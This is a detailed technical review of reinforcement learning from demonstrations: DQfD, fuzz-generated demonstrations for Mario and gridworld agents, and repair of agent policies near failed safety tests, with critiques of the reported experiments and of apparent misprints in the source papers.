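Here $Cov(\tau)$ is the set of states that the trace visits, $Cov_{prev}$ is the set that all earlier generations visited, and $\setminus$ removes the second set from the first. The paper prints the two sets in the opposite order, which counts the old states that the new trace misses. Suppose earlier generations visited 1,000 states. One trace visits 10 of them before the agent dies, and another visits 300 of them and 50 new ones. Under the paper's description in the text, the traces score 0 and 50 before the division. Under the printed formula, they score 990 and 700, so the trace that ends in an early death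 would score higher. This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the program.

For the 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues ran 50 generations of 100 candidates, or 5,000 episodes, on each level. The fitness again combined reward with the number of new states. They kept every trace that finished the level, whereas in 2022 they had kept only the fittest trace of each generation.

### How DQfD uses demonstrations

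An agent that only copies the demonstrated actions cannot improve on them, and it learns nothing about states outside the demonstrations. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018) introduced DQfD, which combines copying with trial and error.

The 2024 Mario version has two replay buffers. One holds the demonstrations permanently. The other is an ordinary buffer that stores the agent's own experiences and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Pretraining updates the network 200,000 times from the demonstrations before the agent starts playing. The agent then plays 15,000 episodes, with half of each training batch drawn from each buffer.

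Both stages minimise a loss with four parts:

$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}$$

The one-step loss $J_{DQ}$ is the squared error of ordinary DDQ. It makes the value of each action consistent with the reward and the value of the next state, so the agent can keep learning by trial and error after pretraining.

The $n$-step loss $J_n$ does the same over ten steps, with the target

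$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n}, a)$$

where $n = 10$. In a demonstration of 300 steps, news of a reward at the end has to pass through about 300 one-step updates to reach the start, but only about 30 ten-step updates.

The margin loss $J_E$ makes the agent prefer the demonstrated action $a_E$:

$$J_E = \max_a \big[ Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a) \big] - Q(s, a_E)$$

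The margin $l$ is 0 for the demonstrated action and positive for every other action. Hester and colleagues set the positive margin to 0.8. Suppose a demonstration shows Mario jumping at the edge of a pit, and the network's estimated values are 5 for jumping and 4.5 for running. The loss is then $(4.5 + 0.8) - 5 = 0.3$, and it falls to 0 once the value of jumping exceeds that of running by at least 0.8.

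Without the margin loss, pretraining can teach the network badly wrong values. Successful demonstrations never show Mario running into the pit, so they contain no evidence that doing so is fatal, and an untrained network might value it at 9. The other two losses use the highest value in the next state, so they would pass this arbitrary 9 back to earlier states. The margin loss prevents this by pushing the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one.

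Fuzzed demonstrations can also disagree, with one trace jumping where another runs, but this doesn't necessarily interfere with learning. If both actions appear equally often in the same state, their margin losses add up to 1.6 whenever their values differ by no more than 0.8. Within that range, the margin loss favors neither action, so the reward determines which one the agent learns to choose.

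The last part, $J_{L2}$, penalises large network weights to keep the network from fitting a small set of demonstrations too closely. Hester and colleagues multiplied it by 0.00001, while Tappler and colleagues list a value of 1 for all three $\lambda$ multipliers. If both calculated the penalty in the same way, it would be 100,000 times as strong in Mario. But Tappler and colleagues also list a weight decay of 0.00005, a common setting with a similar effect, and the 1 may just mean that they didn't scale this setting further.

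The agent's own experiences use every part of the loss except the margin loss, since there is no reason to copy a beginner's actions.

### The Atari results and what came later

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between 3 and 12 times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher on 41 of the 42 games than a strong Q-learning agent trained without demonstrations. That agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the best human demonstration on 14 games. An agent that only imitated the player did worse than the player on every game.

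On 11 games, DQfD scored higher than any earlier deep reinforcement learning method in the comparison. In several of these, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because DQfD's come from its best stretch of 3 million steps, averaged over four runs, while the earlier results come from 100 test episodes of the best agent at its best point in training. The earlier methods also had no demonstrations to learn from.

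Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert with parts of its loss removed. Removing the margin loss hurt performance, and removing the $n$-step loss hurt it nearly as much at the start of training. They also tried starting with demonstrations in an ordinary replay buffer and letting new experience overwrite them, which did worse than DQfD on both games.

The Atari version keeps demonstrations and the agent's own transitions in one buffer and doesn't fix the share of demonstrations. It draws a transition more often when the network's error on it is large, and it gives demonstrations a bonus that makes them more likely to be drawn. On most games, the share of demonstrations levelled off. On the hardest games it rose during training, which Hester and colleagues attribute to the agent reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful. Tappler and colleagues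 fixed the share at one half, so it could not adjust in this way.

Later work suggests that they lost little by doing so. RLPD, which Ball and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), also draws half of each batch from earlier data, and across 30 tasks it performed up to 2.5 times as well as previous methods. The exact share made little difference, although drawing a quarter instead of half made learning slower and less steady on tasks with sparse reward. Instead of a margin loss, RLPD uses layer normalisation to handle untried actions. This rescaling inside the network limits how far the value estimates can drift where there is no data. RLPD also makes many updates for each step in the environment.

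RLPD has become a common choice for robots, where each step of experience is hard to collect. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, uses it as its core algorithm. *USER* (2026), a system for training on real robots, still includes it, with half of each batch drawn from demonstrations.

Other methods extend DQfD to tasks it doesn't suit. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) describes DDPGfD, for continuous actions such as steering angles, and POfD, which depends less on having many good demonstrations. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) adds a memory for tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and the starting situation varies widely.

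Demonstrations are harder to use with PPO, the algorithm used to train the CARLA agent in the fuzzing comparison. PPO has to learn from data collected by the current policy, so mixing in demonstrations breaks an assumption of the method. *Robust Quantum Control using Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration* (2025) therefore uses demonstrations only to pretrain the PPO agent.

The 2024 Mario study used DQfD in nearly its original form. Tappler and colleagues write that any algorithm that learns from demonstrations could replace it, but they didn't try another.

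### The four Mario levels

Tappler and colleagues gave each method 20,000 episodes and repeated each experiment five times. DQfD used 5,000 episodes for fuzzing and 15,000 for training, while DDQ used all 20,000 for training. Both methods learned from ten-step returns, so this part of the loss did not give DQfD an advantage over DDQ.

| Level | Effect of fuzzed demonstrations on reward | Search, fuzzing and pretraining | DQfD, total time | DDQ, total time |
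|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 2.0 hours | 21.2 hours | 25.2 hours |
| 2 | Large: DDQ hardly progressed | 2.0 hours | 22.7 hours | 54.3 hours |
| 3 | Large: DDQ hardly progressed | 1.3 hours | 6.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 4 | Minor | 2.4 hours | 11.1 hours | 13.7 hours |

DDQ was faster only on Level 3, because its agents died early and their episodes were short. On Level 2, agents could get stuck behind obstacles, which made episodes long. The times therefore measure how long agents took to play a fixed number of episodes, not how long they took to learn the level.

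Agents trained for the same number of episodes can also get different amounts of practice. On Level 3, a DDQ episode took about 0.8 seconds of computing time and a DQfD training episode about 1.3 seconds, so the DDQ agents probably saw less of the game. This can't fully explain their failure, since another 15,000 episodes of DDQ training didn't produce a good policy either. On Level 2, DDQ episodes took longer than DQfD episodes, about 9.8 seconds compared with 5.0. The DDQ agents had plenty of practice there, though perhaps much of it in front of a wall, and still hardly progressed.

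Tappler and colleagues measured success in this experiment by reward alone and didn't report how often the DQfD agents failed the safety tests at boundary states. The experiment shows that agents trained with demonstrations get further on Levels 2 and 3, but not how they handle the dangers that the search found.

The experiment would also take a long time to repeat. The code is public, but a single Mario experiment takes between 12 hours and 3 days, according to the software conference ICSE's page for the code, *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing* (2024). Tappler and colleagues didn't apply for ICSE's "Reusable" badge, mainly because the reviewers would probably not have had time to replicate the results.

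### Fuzzed and human demonstrations

To assess the fuzzed demonstrations, one of the authors played each level until there were 50 successful recordings. Agents that learned from these recordings did slightly better on Levels 1, 2 and 4 than agents that learned from fuzzed demonstrations. On Level 3, they gained more from pretraining and learned faster. But their results were less stable, and on Level 2 the worst of the five runs sometimes dropped below every run with fuzzed demonstrations.

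Tappler and colleagues conclude that fuzzed and human demonstrations are mostly on par. However, fuzzing could supply up to 5,000 demonstrations per level, and fifty human recordings were enough to match or slightly beat them, so the comparison doesn't show that one fuzzed demonstration is as useful as one human demonstration. The advantage of fuzzing is that it takes a computer one or two hours and doesn't need a skilled player.

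*Learning from Demonstration without Demonstrations* (2021) uses planning algorithms instead of an expert to find successful runs, then pretrains the agent on these demonstrations. As with the search in Mario, this works because a planner keeps track of what it has already tried, while an untrained agent acts at random.

Recent robot systems more often start with a few human demonstrations and generate more from them. *DemoGen* (2025) generates a new demonstration in 0.01 seconds of computing time, and policies trained on these demonstrations averaged a 74.6% success rate across eight real tasks. *ReinforceGen* (2025) still needs 1 to 10 human demonstrations, but adds reinforcement learning to explore beyond them, which raised success rates. *ScheduleGen* (2026) adapts recorded skills for robots with several arms and plans their movements so the arms don't collide.

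### The gridworlds

Tappler and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four gridworlds, without human demonstrations. Both methods learned the two single-room worlds, DistShift1 and LavaCrossingS9N1, although DDQ was less stable there. Only DQfD learned UnlockPickup and ThreeRoomsLava, which require the agent to complete a chain of subtasks. DDQ failed on ThreeRoomsLava even though the researchers had raised the initial rate of random actions from 10% to 40% to help it explore all the rooms.

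The number of training episodes is unclear. The text gives 1,500 for DQfD and 2,000 for DDQ, but the learning curves run to 20,000. The correct figures are more likely 15,000 and 20,000, because adding the 5,000 fuzzing episodes to DQfD's 15,000 would give both methods equal budgets, as in Mario. With the smaller figures, DQfD would have used 6,500 episodes in total and DDQ 2,000.

The running times also suggest 15,000 training episodes rather than 1,500. In DistShift1, the 200,000 pretraining updates took 1,859 seconds, or about 0.009 seconds each, and the training that followed took about 2,100 seconds. If the agent updated its network at every step and updates took up most of the time, 15,000 episodes would average about 15 steps each, and 1,500 would average about 150. An average of 15 is more plausible for a trained agent crossing one small room.

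| Gridworld | DQfD, total time | DDQ, total time | DDQ time divided by DQfD time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistShift1 | 1.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.4 |
| LavaCrossingS9N1 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| UnlockPickup | 1.8 hours | 20.1 hours | 11.4 |
| ThreeRoomsLava | 4.6 hours | 13.4 hours | 2.9 |

Tappler and colleagues report that DQfD trained 4.45 times faster on average, a figure they get by dividing DDQ's total training time across all four worlds by DQfD's. UnlockPickup accounts for more than half of DDQ's total, and without it the ratio is 2.6. DDQ also never learned UnlockPickup, so it spent its 20 hours there failing in episode after episode. Comparing how long each method takes to reach the same level of skill would be fairer, but DDQ has no such time for the two worlds where it failed.

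Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, found the same weakness in UnlockPickup with a different set-up. They asked a large language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write a small program that plays the game, then pretrained a Q-learning agent on the program's successful runs. They tried four tasks of increasing length: walking to a goal, unlocking a door with a key, UnlockPickup, and a version of UnlockPickup with the door blocked. The agent earned a reward only for completing the task.

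Without help, Q-learning's performance stayed near zero for most of the training on all three tasks with a key. The pretrained agents did much better on those tasks, while on the simple walking task pretraining mainly saved time. The demonstrations don't account for all of the improvement, because the agents also followed the program's advice in half of their exploratory moves during training.

The program was also harder to get right on longer tasks. The language model's first attempt worked for the walking task, but for the longest task Kadkol and Wong had to describe what had gone wrong and ask for a correction about six times.

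### When the demonstrations are flawed

A trace that finishes a Mario level can still contain pointless hops and delays, and the margin loss pushes the agent to copy them. Hester and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to outperform its demonstrations. In Road Runner, DQfD beat the best human score of 20,200. Agents typically do this with a trick that people don't use. But flaws in the demonstrations could matter more in a long task, where one missing skill blocks everything after it.

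Kadkol and Wong tested this by damaging a program that solved UnlockPickup perfectly. They divided the task into eight skills, such as finding the key and walking to the door, and replaced one or two of them with random actions. Agents that pretrained directly on the damaged program's successful runs began well because they copied it. Their reward then fell to almost nothing between 500,000 and 1 million steps. With one damaged skill, the reward had recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps.

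Their alternative keeps information about good states but discards the demonstrated actions. It first trains a network to imitate the damaged program, then runs this network and records the return from each state. A second network learns to predict these returns. The new agent starts with that prediction as the value of *every* action in a state, so its initial values show which states are promising but don't favor any action. When the program was damaged in only one way, these agents reached a reward of about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps for most kinds of damage.

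The effect depended on which skill the program lacked. Acting randomly next to the key or the door did little harm, since the program still picked up the key or opened the door eventually. When it wandered randomly instead of finding the box, its own reward fell to about 0.2, and the agent caught up only near the end of training. When the program lacked the skills for both walking to the door and finding the box, the agent's reward levelled off at around 0.6.

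Kadkol and Wong didn't include DQfD in their comparison, so these results don't show that it would collapse in the same way. They also pretrained without a margin loss, and Hester and colleagues had found that an agent needs to keep using its demonstrations after pretraining.

### Do demonstrations help more on harder tasks?

Tappler and colleagues conclude that fuzzed demonstrations help especially when a task is difficult. The Mario results fit this, but they cover only four levels. Tappler and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Levels 2 and 3 to the layout and partly to the number of test cases, but they give this explanation alongside the results instead of using it to predict them. If a level counts as hard because DDQ fails on it, demonstrations will seem to help most on hard levels. DDQ already did well on Levels 1 and 4, so demonstrations had little left to improve there.

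The time the depth-first search took is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the agents. The search was slowest on Levels 2 and 3, which supports the explanation. But if demonstrations had helped on two levels at random, there would still have been a one-in-six chance that those were the two slowest to search.

The settings could also have favoured DQfD. Tappler and colleagues tuned them on Level 1 until both methods learned well within about 20,000 episodes, then left them unchanged for the other levels. This kept them from choosing settings to suit DQfD on each level, but a hard level may need different settings from an easy one. The agents started with only 10% random actions, falling towards 1%. That is enough exploration for an agent with demonstrations, but a DDQ agent on Level 3 may need more. In ThreeRoomsLava, DDQ still failed when it started at 40%, but nobody has reported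 the same test on Levels 2 and 3.

The evidence is stronger for long chains of subtasks than for tight manoeuvres, where it comes from two Mario levels. DDQ failed on both gridworlds with such chains, Kadkol and Wong found a similar pattern with different code and demonstrations, and DQfD set records on several Atari games where rewards are hard to find. In all of these tasks, an agent without help rarely or never reaches the reward it should learn from, whereas a demonstration includes it.

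In either case, somebody or something has to solve the task first, and a search can take a long time when mistakes have delayed effects. A list of actions is also useful only if the level stays the same. If the key and door move between episodes, each new layout needs its own search.

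## Repairing a policy with demonstrations near its failures

When an agent fails its tests, developers usually adjust the reward or the training settings and train a new agent from scratch. In the 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues compare this to rewriting a whole program every time a test fails. Their method, which they call policy repair, keeps the trained policy and corrects it around the places where it failed, using fuzzed demonstrations of those places. A good repair removes the failures that the tests found, preserves the agent's performance elsewhere and introduces no new failures.

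The procedure has six steps:

1. Test the policy at the boundary states and list those where it fails. These are the repair states.
2. Go through the fuzzed demonstrations and copy every step that lies within a set distance of a repair state into the permanent demonstration buffer.
3. Run the unrepaired policy until its own experience fills the ordinary replay buffer.
4. Pretrain the network on batches from both buffers, gradually raising the share of demonstrations from zero to a target.
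5. Let the agent play, and keep training it on both buffers, as in DQfD.
6. Test again. If the agent still fails somewhere, add the new repair states to the old ones and go back to step 2.

### Selecting the demonstration steps

Let $S_R$ be the set of repair states and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of fuzzed demonstrations. The repair data are then

$$RE = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i) \in \tau \;:\; \tau \in \mathcal{T},\ d(s_i, s_R) \le \Delta \text{ for some } s_R \in S_R\}$$

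where $d$ measures the distance between two states and $\Delta$ is the largest distance allowed. In Mario, $d$ is simply the difference in horizontal position. Tappler and colleagues set $\Delta$ to the number of steps in a test multiplied by the average distance that Mario moves in one step, so it is roughly the distance he covers during a test.

Suppose a test lasts 40 steps and Mario moves 3 units per step, so $\Delta$ is 120 units. If the agent fails a test that begins at position 1,000, the repair uses all demonstration steps between positions 880 and 1,120. The agent can learn a safer approach from the steps before 1,000, and the steps after it cover what the agent has to do to pass.

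Every selected step comes from a run that finished the level, so the action worked in that run. But horizontal distance doesn't account for Mario's height and speed or the positions of the enemies. If the agent dies on the ground and all the demonstrations cross that stretch on a high platform, the buffer will contain no helpful steps, even though many match the agent's horizontal position. Tappler and colleagues suggest searching the environment for more demonstrations when there are too few near a repair state, but counting steps wouldn't reveal that the nearby ones don't help.

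Tappler and colleagues also mention a simpler distance, which compares how many steps into their runs two states occur. This works only if the runs have similar lengths. A demonstration in which Mario waits 20 steps for an enemy to pass would be 20 steps behind the others from then on. A gridworld needs a different distance, because two neighbouring cells can have a wall between them. They don't say which one they used there.

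### Raising the share of demonstrations

Ordinary DQfD pretraining uses demonstrations alone. If a repair did this, the network would train on a few short stretches of the level for 200,000 updates. One set of weights produces the values for every screen, so these updates would also change the agent's behaviour in places that the repair data don't cover. Tappler and colleagues therefore begin with batches made up of the old policy's experience and add demonstrations slowly. At update $i$ of $N$, the number of demonstration steps in a batch of size $k$ is

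$$n_i = \left\lceil k \cdot \frac{i}{N} \cdot r_{\text{target}} \right\rceil$$

They use $k = 32$, $N = 200{,}000$ and a target share of one half. Midway through pretraining, at update 100,000, the share is a quarter, so each batch contains 8 demonstration steps and 24 steps from the old policy. At the end it contains 16 of each. The number of demonstration steps per batch goes up by one every 12,500 updates, and demonstrations make up about 27% of all pretraining data.

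Tappler and colleagues also cut the weight of the margin loss, which pushes the agent towards the demonstrated action, from 1 to 0.1. Midway through pretraining, the loss applies to 8 of the 32 steps in each batch. In ordinary DQfD pretraining, it applies to all 32 at a weight of 1, so its total weight is 40 times as large.

After pretraining, the agent plays 5,000 episodes, and half of each batch still consists of demonstrations. Each decay now multiplies the rate of random actions by 0.99999 instead of 0.999999, so the agent explores less. (The paper calls 0.99999 the exploration rate, but an agent with that rate would act almost entirely at random.) Tappler and colleagues reduce exploration because, they say, the policies under repair already perform well. That is true of their Level 4 agent but not their Level 3 agent.

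| Setting | DQfD from scratch | Repair | Second repair on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data | Whole level | Near failed tests | Near failed tests and near the point where the agent died |
| Pretraining updates | 200,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Demonstration steps per batch in pretraining | 32 | Rising from 0 to 16 | Rising from 0 to 16 |
| Weight of the margin loss | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Training episodes | 15,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

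The old policy's experience preserves the agent's earlier behaviour only loosely. The margin loss doesn't apply to this experience, so training on it ties the network's value estimates to the rewards the old policy received without requiring the network to keep choosing the same actions. If the network values jumping at 5.0 and running at 4.9, a small shift in either estimate can reverse the choice.

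This experience also disappears quickly once the agent starts playing again. If each episode lasted 200 steps, new experience would replace all 20,000 stored steps within 100 of the 5,000 episodes.

### Level 3: passing the tests and still dying

Tappler and colleagues present repair results for Levels 3 and 4. On each level, they started from one DDQ agent trained for 15,000 episodes and repeated every repair five times.

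The Level 3 agent played poorly because DDQ had hardly progressed on that level. The first repair brought the share of failed tests close to zero, but the repaired agents still earned little reward because they died at a point in the level that the test suite didn't cover.

An agent could pass all 31 tests without ever being able to finish the level, because it doesn't have to reach the boundary states by itself. Even if it always dies a third of the way through, the tests still place it at every boundary state in the remaining two thirds.

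The written procedure takes its repair states only from failed tests, so Tappler and colleagues would have had little left to repair if they had followed it alone. But they were also watching the reward. They used episode lengths to work out where the agents were dying and added demonstration steps from around that point. They expected the policy to need a larger change this time, so they raised the weight of the margin loss to 1 and the number of pretraining updates to 500,000. Together, these changes gave the demonstrated actions 25 times as much weight over the whole of pretraining.

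The second repair raised the reward above that of the DQfD agents, which had learned the level with demonstrations from the start. The share of failed tests stayed low. However, the repaired agents had trained for 25,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for the DQfD agents. Tappler and colleagues treat the result as a sign that more training with fuzzed demonstrations would also have improved the DQfD agents.

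It is also unclear which of the three changes raised the reward, because Tappler and colleagues didn't try them separately. The added demonstrations probably mattered, because they showed a way past the point where the agents were dying. But stronger supervision or longer pretraining might have helped without them.

### Level 4: failures that moved

The Level 4 agent already earned a high reward, so it mainly needed to become safer. The first repair made it less safe overall. The repaired agents passed most of the tests that the original agent had failed, but they failed others that it had passed. A new failure of this kind is a regression. The number of failed tests after a repair is

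$$\text{failures after} = \text{failures before} - \text{fixed} + \text{regressions}$$

Suppose an agent fails 4 of the 16 tests on Level 4. A repair fixes 3 of these failures but causes 5 regressions, so the agent now fails 6 tests. A developer who retested only the original 4 would think the repair had cut the number of failures from 4 to 1.

Tappler and colleagues report that the first repair changed the policy considerably and made its reward unstable, even though they had chosen settings meant to change it carefully. One possible reason is that some of the tested states are in neither buffer. The old policy's experience comes from ordinary play, whereas the tests put the agent in states from the reference trace. The agent may have passed a test in a state that it never reaches by itself. The ordinary buffer then has no experience of that state, and the repair selects no demonstrations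 for it because the agent passed. Training on other states can change the network's values for that state, with no data to correct them.

Eniser and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their 2025 experiments, where they trained agents partly from states where testing had exposed a fault. They suggest that on a hard task, an agent practising on these states quickly forgets how to solve the task from its normal start, so training goes back and forth without progress. They also warn that an agent can overfit when only a few such states are known. The Level 4 suite has only 16 tests, and the first repair selected demonstrations only near the tests the agent had failed.

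The second repair used demonstrations near both the old and the new failures, and it fixed most of them. One test still failed in three of the five runs. Even if it failed every time in those three runs, its failures would make up less than 4% of all the tests executed across the five runs.

This is a clear improvement on the 16 tests, but each round makes the suite less useful for finding regressions. In the first round, the tests the agent had passed could reveal damage in places the repair data didn't cover. Once the agent failed some of those tests, the repair data grew to include their surroundings. After several rounds, the repair data may cover most of the places the suite tests, and any remaining failures could lie between those places.

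### Repair compared with extended training

To check whether the repaired agents had improved simply because they had more training, Tappler and colleagues continued the original DDQ training of the same agents for another 15,000 episodes, without demonstrations. On Level 3, the extra training didn't make the agent safer and still didn't produce a good policy. On Level 4, it could make the agent less safe, despite the penalty for dying.

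Each method used 30,000 episodes, including the original 15,000. Extended training added another 15,000. Repair added two rounds of 5,000, and fuzzing used the remaining 5,000.

This budget doesn't include the pretraining updates, which add no episodes because they use stored data. The two repairs on Level 3 needed 700,000 of these updates. At the speed of the original DQfD pretraining, they would take about an hour and a half, while 15,000 DDQ episodes on this level take only about three hours. The budget also leaves out the test runs and the episodes that refill the replay buffer before each repair. More computing time might have helped the extended training a little, but nothing in its results suggests that it was about to succeed.

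Tappler and colleagues conclude that repair can reliably improve safety, while extended training doesn't necessarily improve it. Their results support the claim about training better than the claim about repair. A single repair made the Level 4 agent less safe, and on Level 3 it produced an agent that passed its tests but couldn't play the level. In both cases the good result came after a second round of repair, and on Level 3 that round depended on a person noticing where the agent died.

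### The lava gridworld and a possible misprint

Tappler and colleagues also repaired a DDQ agent in the ThreeRoomsLava gridworld. The original agent tended to enter cells where one wrong move is dangerous. The repaired agents avoided these cells and reached the goal in fewer steps.

According to the paper's text, the original agent's failure rate over 5,000 tests was 0.16, and repair reduced it to 0.0062 on average. But the accompanying chart's scale stops at 0.03, which is too low to show 0.16 but high enough to show 0.016.

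| | If the original value is 0.16 | If the original value is 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 5,000 tests before repair | 800 | 80 |
| Failures in 5,000 tests after repair | 31 | 31 |
| Reduction | 96% | 61% |

Other figures in the paper also point to 0.016. Tappler and colleagues describe the results of extended training as unusually variable, with a standard deviation of 0.013. That would be a large spread around a failure rate of 0.016 but an unremarkable one around 0.16. The reported significance level, $p < 0.01$, doesn't help decide between the two values, because with 5,000 independent tests before and after repair, even a fall from 80 failures to 31 would be far too large to be due to chance.

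*Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives the location of the public raw results, so a reader can check the value without repeating the experiment. Until someone corrects the text or the chart, 61% is the safer figure to quote. Either way, repair reduced the failures, but extended training did not.

Tappler and colleagues didn't repair agents in the other three gridworlds. UnlockPickup has no safety violations to repair. They left out DistShift1 and LavaCrossingS9N1 because the agents there had learned to complete the task in a reasonable number of episodes. But the Level 4 agent was unsafe despite its high reward, so an agent that usually reaches the goal may still walk too close to the lava. Only Level 4 provides evidence on whether repair also helps agents that already play well, and testing repair in these two worlds could have provided more.

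### One base agent and no control for the selection

The five repairs on each level all started from the same agent, so the differences between them show how much the result of a repair varies by chance, but not how much it varies between agents. Another DDQ agent with the same training might have failed different tests, or failed in places with fewer useful demonstrations. The Level 4 regressions could be typical of repair or specific to that agent. Repairing five different agents once each would have taken the same number of repairs and given better evidence about agents in general, though each agent would also have needed its own run of extended training for comparison.

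The experiments also don't show whether it helps to select demonstrations near the failures. Tappler and colleagues compare repair only with extended training, which uses no demonstrations. None of the agents they repaired had learned from demonstrations before, and DDQ had failed to learn either Level 3 or ThreeRoomsLava. Demonstrations from anywhere in these tasks might have improved the agents.

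A fairer comparison would be to repair the same agent with the same number of demonstration steps, chosen at random from the whole level, and leave everything else unchanged. If the selected steps removed more failures than the random ones, selecting them would be worth the effort. On Level 4, random steps might do better, because they would include places where the agent already succeeded and so might prevent some regressions. It would also be useful to repair a DQfD agent. It has already trained on demonstrations from the whole level, so any improvement would have to come from concentrating on its failures or from the extra training.

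### What a held-out suite would add

After each repair, Tappler and colleagues retested the agent on the same suite they had used to decide where to collect the repair data. A low failure rate on this suite shows that the agent has learned to handle those particular situations, but not whether it has become safer in similar ones it didn't practise.

The occasional random actions vary these tests a little. A held-out suite would be more independent, because its tests would not influence the repair data, the settings or the decision to run another round.

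The easiest way to build such a suite would be to set aside some of the boundary states, but the held-out tests can then overlap with the repair data. Suppose $\Delta$ is 120 units, as before, and the developer repairs a failure at position 1,150 and holds out the test at position 1,000. The repair uses demonstrations from 1,030 to 1,270, and the held-out test runs from 1,000 to about 1,120, so most of the held-out stretch is in the repair data. To avoid this overlap, a held-out test has to start more than 240 units before a repair state or more than 120 units after it. On a level with 16 boundary states, this may leave very few tests.

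The developer could instead rerun the depth-first search with the actions in a different order, which may produce a different reference trace with its own boundary states. The interval suite that Tappler and colleagues introduced in 2022 can show whether a repair also works from states other than the one where the agent failed, but it can't reveal failures in other parts of the level.

Some later studies set tests aside from the start. Kang and colleagues keep 1,000 random configurations for each task as an independent test set. After retraining an agent on the failures that a fuzzer found, they use this set to measure how well the improvement generalises and how many regressions the retraining causes. The original agent passes most of these configurations, so the set is good at detecting regressions. Their Mountain Car agent, for example, fails about 11 of the 1,000 and passes the other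 989. Suppose a repair fixes 6 of the 11 failures but causes regressions in 5 of the 989 passes, a rate of only 0.5%. The agent now fails 10 configurations, so the regressions have cancelled most of the repair's benefit.

With only 11 failures, such a set gives a rough estimate of how many failures a repair removes. A separate set of held-out failures would measure this better. *FailPoint-X* (2026) provides one for robot policies that developers retrain on recordings of people taking over from the robot. The set contains 384 points from earlier failed runs, stored as simulator states, and was finalized before the first held-out run. Each policy continues from every point three times, for a total of 1,152 runs. Simulator crashes count as failures, so a policy can't benefit from missing runs. The evaluation also includes runs from normal starting positions, which can show whether a policy that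 recovers better has become worse at the ordinary task.

For Mario, the equivalent would be one group of held-out dangerous situations and another of complete runs from the start of the level. The reward curves in the 2024 study partly substitute for the complete runs, and Tappler and colleagues discovered from them that the Level 3 agents were still dying. But the curves come from training, when the agent still takes some random actions, and they don't show how often it dies.

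A developer can also use tests to decide whether to accept a repair. The 2024 procedure always continues with the repaired policy, without such a check. *RoboEvo²* (2026) describes a robot system that combines a trained policy with skills written as code. The system keeps a revised skill only if the robot then completes the whole task and still succeeds in the cases where it previously succeeded using that skill.

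A rule like this would have rejected the first repair on Level 4. The second repair would then have started from the original agent instead of the damaged one, with the newly failed tests added to its data. It is unknown whether that would have worked better. The rule also requires more testing for a neural network than for code. When a skill written as code changes, the system has to repeat only the tasks that use it. Changing a network's weights can affect the agent's behaviour anywhere, so the developer would have to repeat every test the agent had passed. If the developer then uses those tests to choose which repairs to keep, the final failure rate has to be measured on a separate set.

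## Other ways to repair a policy

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues defined policy repair and applied it to a neural network that had learned Mountain Car by reinforcement learning. Tappler and colleagues' claim that their 2024 study is the first to discuss repair for deep reinforcement learning is therefore too broad. Zhou and Gao's method needs a model that predicts how the car will move, while the Mario repair needs only the game and demonstrations near the failures. Other methods need still more information, but some of them provide a proof of safety.

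### Counting what a repair fixes and what it breaks

Suppose an agent fails 50 of 1,000 tests. A repair fixes 40 of these failures, but the agent now fails 15 tests that it used to pass. The number of failures is then

$$50 - 40 + 15 = 25$$

A second repair that fixes 25 failures and causes no regressions also leaves 25. The two repaired agents have the same fail frequency, but the developer already knew about every failure that remains after the second repair. After the first, 15 of the 25 failures are in situations where the agent used to be reliable and where people had perhaps come to rely on it.

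A report on a repair should therefore give both numbers with their totals, such as 40 of 50 failures fixed (80%) and 15 of 950 passes broken (1.6%). In this example, a regression rate of 4.2% would break about 40 passes, as many as the failures fixed.

Some recent studies do report both. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) sets tasks that each involve correcting a small game-playing network with one wrong output. Two attempted repairs made the network worse, so the study reports a "no-harm" score beside the repair rate. It also judges a repair by how well the network then plays, because several corrections can be equally good.

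Repair that allows no regressions can fix very little. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes attempts at such repair for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. When no regressions were allowed on either the training or the test data, the number of repairs was very small, such as 0 or 1. Sometimes the weights hardly changed.

### Learning from a safety controller

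Zhou and colleagues pair the trained policy with a safety controller. Before each action, the controller uses its model to check whether the system could still stay safe for the next $T$ steps. If it could not, the controller substitutes an action that begins a safe sequence. Repair means changing the policy's weights $\theta$ so that the controller rarely has to step in:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi^{safe}(x, \pi_\theta(x)) \ne \pi_\theta(x)\}\,\big]$$

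Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the policy's action in state $x$ and $\pi^{safe}$ is the action after the controller's check. (The paper prints "=" instead of "≠", which would ask for as many interventions as possible.)

The basic algorithm runs the policy and the controller together and records the resulting safe runs. It trains the policy to imitate all the runs recorded so far, then repeats until the controller doesn't intervene in a whole batch, which was 20 runs in Mountain Car. By the calculation for passing tests, 20 runs without intervention rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so meeting this stopping rule is weak evidence of safety.

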